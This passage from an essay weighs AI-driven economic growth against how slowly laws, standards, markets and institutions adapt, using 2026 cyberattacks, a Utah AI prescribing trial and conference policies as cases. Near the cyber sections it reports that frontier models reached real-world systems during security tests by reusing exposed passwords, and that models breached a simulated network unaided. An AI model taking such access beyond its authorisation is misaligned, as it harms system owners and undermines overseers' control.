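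A Financial Times survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, published on 18 October 2026, is less informative about speed. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years, but a significant gain might mean an extra half a percentage point of growth a year or an extra ten points. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute study in which roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

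Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The assumptions that matter most are how easily tasks can replace one another, how fast companies can build robots and factories, and whether governments will change rules that stand in the way.

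### How easily tasks replace one another

The formula is extremely sensitive to σ, and nobody has measured it well. Most estimates are for how easily machines can replace workers in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts this at 0.3 and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.3, making the tasks that account for 90% of spending free raises output 2.7-fold. At 0.87, it raises output almost five-million-fold, which mainly shows that the formula breaks down when AI work is treated as free. If AI could increase the work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

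Jones and Tonetti argue that the true σ for tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates include cases in which a machine takes over a whole task from a person. They also argue that if computing could easily replace other work, the share of national income that firms pay for computers should have grown as computing got cheaper. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%.

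This is good evidence that cheaper computing alone does not transform an economy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because older computers could not do most of the work that was holding output back. If AI could eventually do every task, σ would affect the path of growth but could not cap it. Much therefore depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. All three require physical work as well as thinking, and the teaching and dementia care also require a family's trust.

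### How fast companies can build robots and factories

Output can't grow by 30% a year for long unless the stock of machines and buildings also grows quickly or becomes much more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the United States starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output and invests 20% of output each year, which adds 8% to the capital stock. Wear and tear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3%. For it to grow by 30%, investment would have to add 35% a year, which would take almost nine tenths of output at today's ratio of capital to output. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that earn back their purchase price much faster than most do now.

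An AI worker that costs $15,000 and produces as much as an average American would easily qualify, but it can't do physical work without a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of that cost, though they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. Adding one such robot for each AI worker raises c to $115,000 and increases the share of output that the economy must invest from 20% to 83%. Not every AI worker needs a robot, and mass production should make robots cheaper, perhaps very quickly. But by this calculation, cheap AI is not enough for explosive growth if much of the remaining work is physical.

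China gives some idea of what is possible. Its economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, who think AI could help double the higher figure. But China was largely copying factories that already existed elsewhere, while an economy full of robots would have to develop new ones. The economists quoted on this point in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect power plants, data centres and robot factories to take many years to build.

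Land and energy seem less likely to stop growth early. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before either ran out, even if people used them no more efficiently than they do now. This is an estimate of the eventual limit, and it leaves out how quickly anyone could get permission to build on the land.

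### Whether rules give way

The economist Eli Dourado argues that better technology can't fix the largest sectors because their main constraints aren't technological. Local planning rules limit housing, and permits delay power lines and transport projects. In medicine, the cost of clinical trials has risen from about $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of how the industry runs them. Dourado once expected the internet to break the hold of American estate agents, but it didn't. AI may greatly increase the supply of films, articles and games, but media make up only about 2% of the world economy.

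In the bottleneck formula, a rule that prevents AI from improving a task has the same effect as AI being unable to improve it. If rules kept the tasks that make up 40% of spending as they are now, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its current level at a σ of 0.5, however good AI became at everything else. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 10% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from dropping it would be so large. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect attempts to restrain AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear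 weapons without stopping it.

That argument is convincing for AI models, which people can copy and move across borders, but much less so for housing, which needs local permits. Large gains from building more homes have been available in expensive cities for decades, but the rules that limit building have survived because existing owners benefit from scarcity and vote locally. AI could raise the cost of such rules enough to change the politics, or let other places grow so fast that voters noticed what they were missing, but neither would happen as fast as software changes.

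## How fast institutions can adapt

Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, just as planning rules delay new housing. They can also leave people unprotected if someone can use a new AI ability to cause harm before anyone has agreed on a defence. How often that happens depends on how long institutions take to respond and who gets the ability first.

### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which people notice a risk, decide how to respond, and then carry out the response while checking that it works. Any of these steps can be slow. With smoking, the third step was slow, and governments took decades to act after the harm was widely known. Bernardi and colleagues expect the first step to be difficult with AI, because AI's role in a harm is often indirect. A rejected job applicant,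 for example, may never learn that the employer used AI.

Governments can decide quickly when legislators agree. In March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the American government enacted a relief package of about $2 trillion. Decisions usually take much longer. The table gives an example or a typical time for each of four kinds of response, and shows how many times AI time horizons would double over that period. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, and its earlier estimate was seven months.

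| Response | Start and end | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 11 | 6 |
| Technical standard | Typical international (ISO) standard, from proposal to publication | about 3 years | 10 | 5 |
| Court ruling | Oracle's copyright case against Google, from lawsuit to Supreme Court ruling | 10 years 8 months | 36 | 18 |
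| School curriculum | England's current reform, from start of review to planned first lessons | 4 years 2 months | 14 | 7 |

The court case was unusually long. American federal civil cases that go to trial typically take about three years to reach it, though appeals can add several more. The other times exclude much of the implementation. The EU phased in the AI Act's obligations after the law entered into force, and a standard has no effect until firms follow it. An eleven-year-old who starts secondary school under England's new curriculum in 2028 will leave in the mid-2030s.

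Technology can also change while a law is being drafted. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had mostly dealt with AI built for specific uses.

### What happens during a two-year delay

If a law takes two years to pass, which is as long as an American bill has before it lapses, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would double 6.7 times in that period, growing about a hundredfold. The best public models would go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow only elevenfold in the same two years.

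Halving the doubling time roughly squares the change during a fixed delay. To keep that change at elevenfold, legislators would now have to pass a law in about a year, and very few legislatures have halved the time they take to do so.

The trend may not last two years, and it was measured on tasks with checkable answers. Even if the horizon does grow a hundredfold, how outdated a law becomes depends on how it is written. A law against fraud still applies when fraudsters get better software, but a law that lists particular models or test scores could be obsolete before it takes effect. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a law only distinguishes between decisions that are fully automated and those that are not, companies have little reason to develop better forms of oversight in between. Legislators can avoid some of the mismatch between laws and AI by writing rules about harms and responsibilities,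 although they still need to know roughly what AI can do to choose sensible ones.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor think there is time

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor also find slow adoption reassuring. They argue that institutions don't have to keep up with AI models, because most benefits and risks appear only when people use the models, and people adopt them most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

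Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, since complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

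Learning from experience is also slow when errors are dangerous. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because companies could not safely let cars crash millions of times to learn.

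This account is convincing for hospitals and cars, but regulators may not use the time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe regulators as slow to deal with social media. They point out that investigators can usually find out why a vehicle crashed, whereas researchers still disagree about which social harms recommendation algorithms cause. Regulators had well over a decade to respond to social media, but they were still trying to establish what harm it caused.

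The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions will absorb AI slowly, but argues that this doesn't show how large the eventual change will be. It also suggests that AI resembles smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, more than electricity, which took decades. The first point is right, but it matters less for adaptation, because even an enormous change is easier to manage over forty years than over four. The second is more troubling, because regulators struggled to deal with social media.

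### People who don't have to wait

Slow adoption offers little protection against attackers. A hospital that wants to use AI has to test it, train staff and answer for the AI's mistakes, but a criminal can start using AI to attack the hospital immediately.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They say their case on misuse rests on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society has prepared, and that it never depended on slow adoption. Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically, for instance by feeding a program strange inputs until it crashes. Such tools have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. They still came to be used mainly for defense, partly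 because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down leading websites.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a reason to doubt that defenders will do as well with AI (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that attackers know at once whether an attack has worked, which makes attacks easy to automate. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on systems that people are using. A faulty fix can shut down a company's network just as an attack would, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

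The two views are compatible if finding a flaw and fixing it are separate jobs. AI can help defenders find flaws as quickly as attackers do, but only defenders then have to get the fix approved, tested and installed, which is the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

AI companies can use new models in their own research without waiting for other institutions to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that obstacles outside the model would remain, such as the need for real-world data or a regulator's approval. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors.

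METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Hospitals and courts could still adapt slowly however quickly the models improve, but institutions now have less time between one level of ability and the next. Some risks have also already arisen without any customer adopting AI, contrary to the claim that risks arise when it is deployed. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

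### Preparing before an ability spreads

One response is to keep most people from getting access to dangerous AI abilities. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this gets harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic offered similar performance for a tenth of that. They therefore recommend more adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from AI without changing what it can do or who has it.

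Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. A company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its staff's names and contact details off the internet. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting how many people can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, for example by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy. All three still work if the criminal switches to another model.

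The time available to prepare for a new AI ability depends on how quickly that ability spreads. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this time the "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee what bad actors will be able to do with AI, and ends when AI with that ability is widely available. Toner points out that the most advanced models at any time need enormous computers, so governments can track who has them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may need only a good gaming computer a couple of years later. A government that wanted to stop people from ever using AI to make smallpox would have to monitor more and more computers each year.

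The buffer helps only if people can finish adapting before it ends. The table shows a hypothetical case in which experts foresee an ability twelve months before it becomes widely available. Institutions then need three months to accept the warning, six to decide what to do and twelve to do it.

| Situation | Buffer | Time needed to adapt | Time without full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months |
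| Experts foresee the ability four months earlier | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Companies also delay open release by three months | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| Government has already agreed on a plan | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| The ability spreads twice as fast | 6 | 21 | 15 |

Toner supports lengthening the buffer through both better forecasts and short delays before release. Having a plan ready helps about as much in this example, and unlike a delayed release, it does not require every AI company to cooperate. Defenders may also save time by using AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that it could help rewrite old, insecure software, which would shorten the longest step.

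Toner does not promise that this will be enough, and she thinks our chances would be poor if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think restrictions on AI can gain a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to work on defence. But they describe the American federal government as bad at this kind of work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

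### Three months' warning of cyberattacks

Events in 2026 provide a partial test. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Software makers were soon fixing flaws at record rates, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in October alone. Attacks had still not risen comparably in late September.

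Then on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate, although not all of the breaches involved AI.

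The warning came about three months before the rise, so the first step of adaptation worked. Software makers also wrote fixes quickly. Getting thousands of organisations to install updates, delete forgotten accounts and check what they had exposed to the internet was slower. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Security experts had been recommending these measures for years, so many organisations probably needed staff and money more than another warning.

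We can't tell how many attacks the fixes prevented. The response was quick but incomplete, and today's attacks may be among the easier ones to stop. The NCSC notes that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which may change.

A more serious warning came on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and the models had some accidental extra access. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. If cheap open models catch up within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, the time defenders have to prepare before then is already running out.

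### A small trial in Utah

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in fields such as medicine, but on 5 October 2026 a state-approved trial began in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the rules. The AI, from Nolla Health, treats only acne and can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

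The state gave permission quickly, partly because it allowed so little. Doctors also look for problems while the trial is running, so the last step of adaptation overlaps with the first. The small number of patients limits what they can find. If they see no errors among 100 patients, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 3%, and after 500 that it is below 0.6%. Harm that affected one patient in a thousand would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

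That is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most bad reactions are mild and end when the patient stops treatment, but the same scheme would be reckless for blood thinners. Utah has found a quick way to start learning about low-risk uses, but it is too early to know whether the AI prescribes well. The trial also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than it first appears, because moving from acne creams to dangerous drugs in such stages would take years.

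### Twice as many papers, fewer students

Academic conferences can change their rules every year, which makes them among the fastest institutions to adapt. In 2026 STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, offered authors optional automated feedback on their papers. For 2027 its programme committee changed the submission rules because it thought AI had made it too easy to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The new rules, described in *Explaining the New Policies*, limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public with the authors' names attached, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

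The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At three reviews per paper, that is about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The new rules did not keep the workload down, though it might have been higher without them. A limit of five papers per author affects only the most prolific, so the total can still double if many people submit one or two each. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper in 2027, while everyone else may submit up to 20.

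The videos should expose authors who don't understand their own results, though the committee can judge whether this works only after reviewing the papers. But the computer scientist Uriel Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers written almost entirely by AI increasingly match the quality of those at leading conferences. A correct and important proof is just as true if its author explains it badly, so conferences may have to decide whether they exist to judge results or people, which will take longer than writing new rules.

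Students have also reacted quickly. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). It fell 18% over two years, which implies a drop of about 7% in the first year, so the decline has sped up. Graduate enrolment fell 27% over the same two years. Press reports attribute the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, though enrolment figures can't show why students chose something else.

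No committee had to approve this change, because each student could decide alone. But a student who avoids computer science in 2026 is predicting the job market of 2030, and such predictions have been wrong before. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. In the slides, Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will keep growing for decades. If students had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would now be short of radiologists.

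Programming may turn out differently, since AI already writes most of the code at some companies. Even so, if too few students enrol now, universities can't quickly make up the shortage of graduates later. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman found that American engineering went through cycles in which high salaries attracted too many students and the resulting glut drove too many away. The recent fall in enrolment was fast, but nobody will know for several years whether it was wise.

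### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call came quickly, but it is only part of the first step of adaptation, and governments have not yet decided anything in response.

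A year would be very fast for a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is one of the great successes of international regulation. Scientists first warned of the danger in 1974 and reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Agreement was easier because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were within reach. The countries with the most advanced AI have much more to lose from restricting it, and AI has no substitute.

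Even if governments met the deadline, AI time horizons would have grown about tenfold by then at the current rate. Most countries would still need to pass laws to implement the agreement. If that took another two years, time horizons would double ten times over the whole process, growing about a thousandfold. Negotiators could reduce the risk of an obsolete agreement by creating a body that can update the agreement's technical rules without a new treaty. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can similarly tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers.
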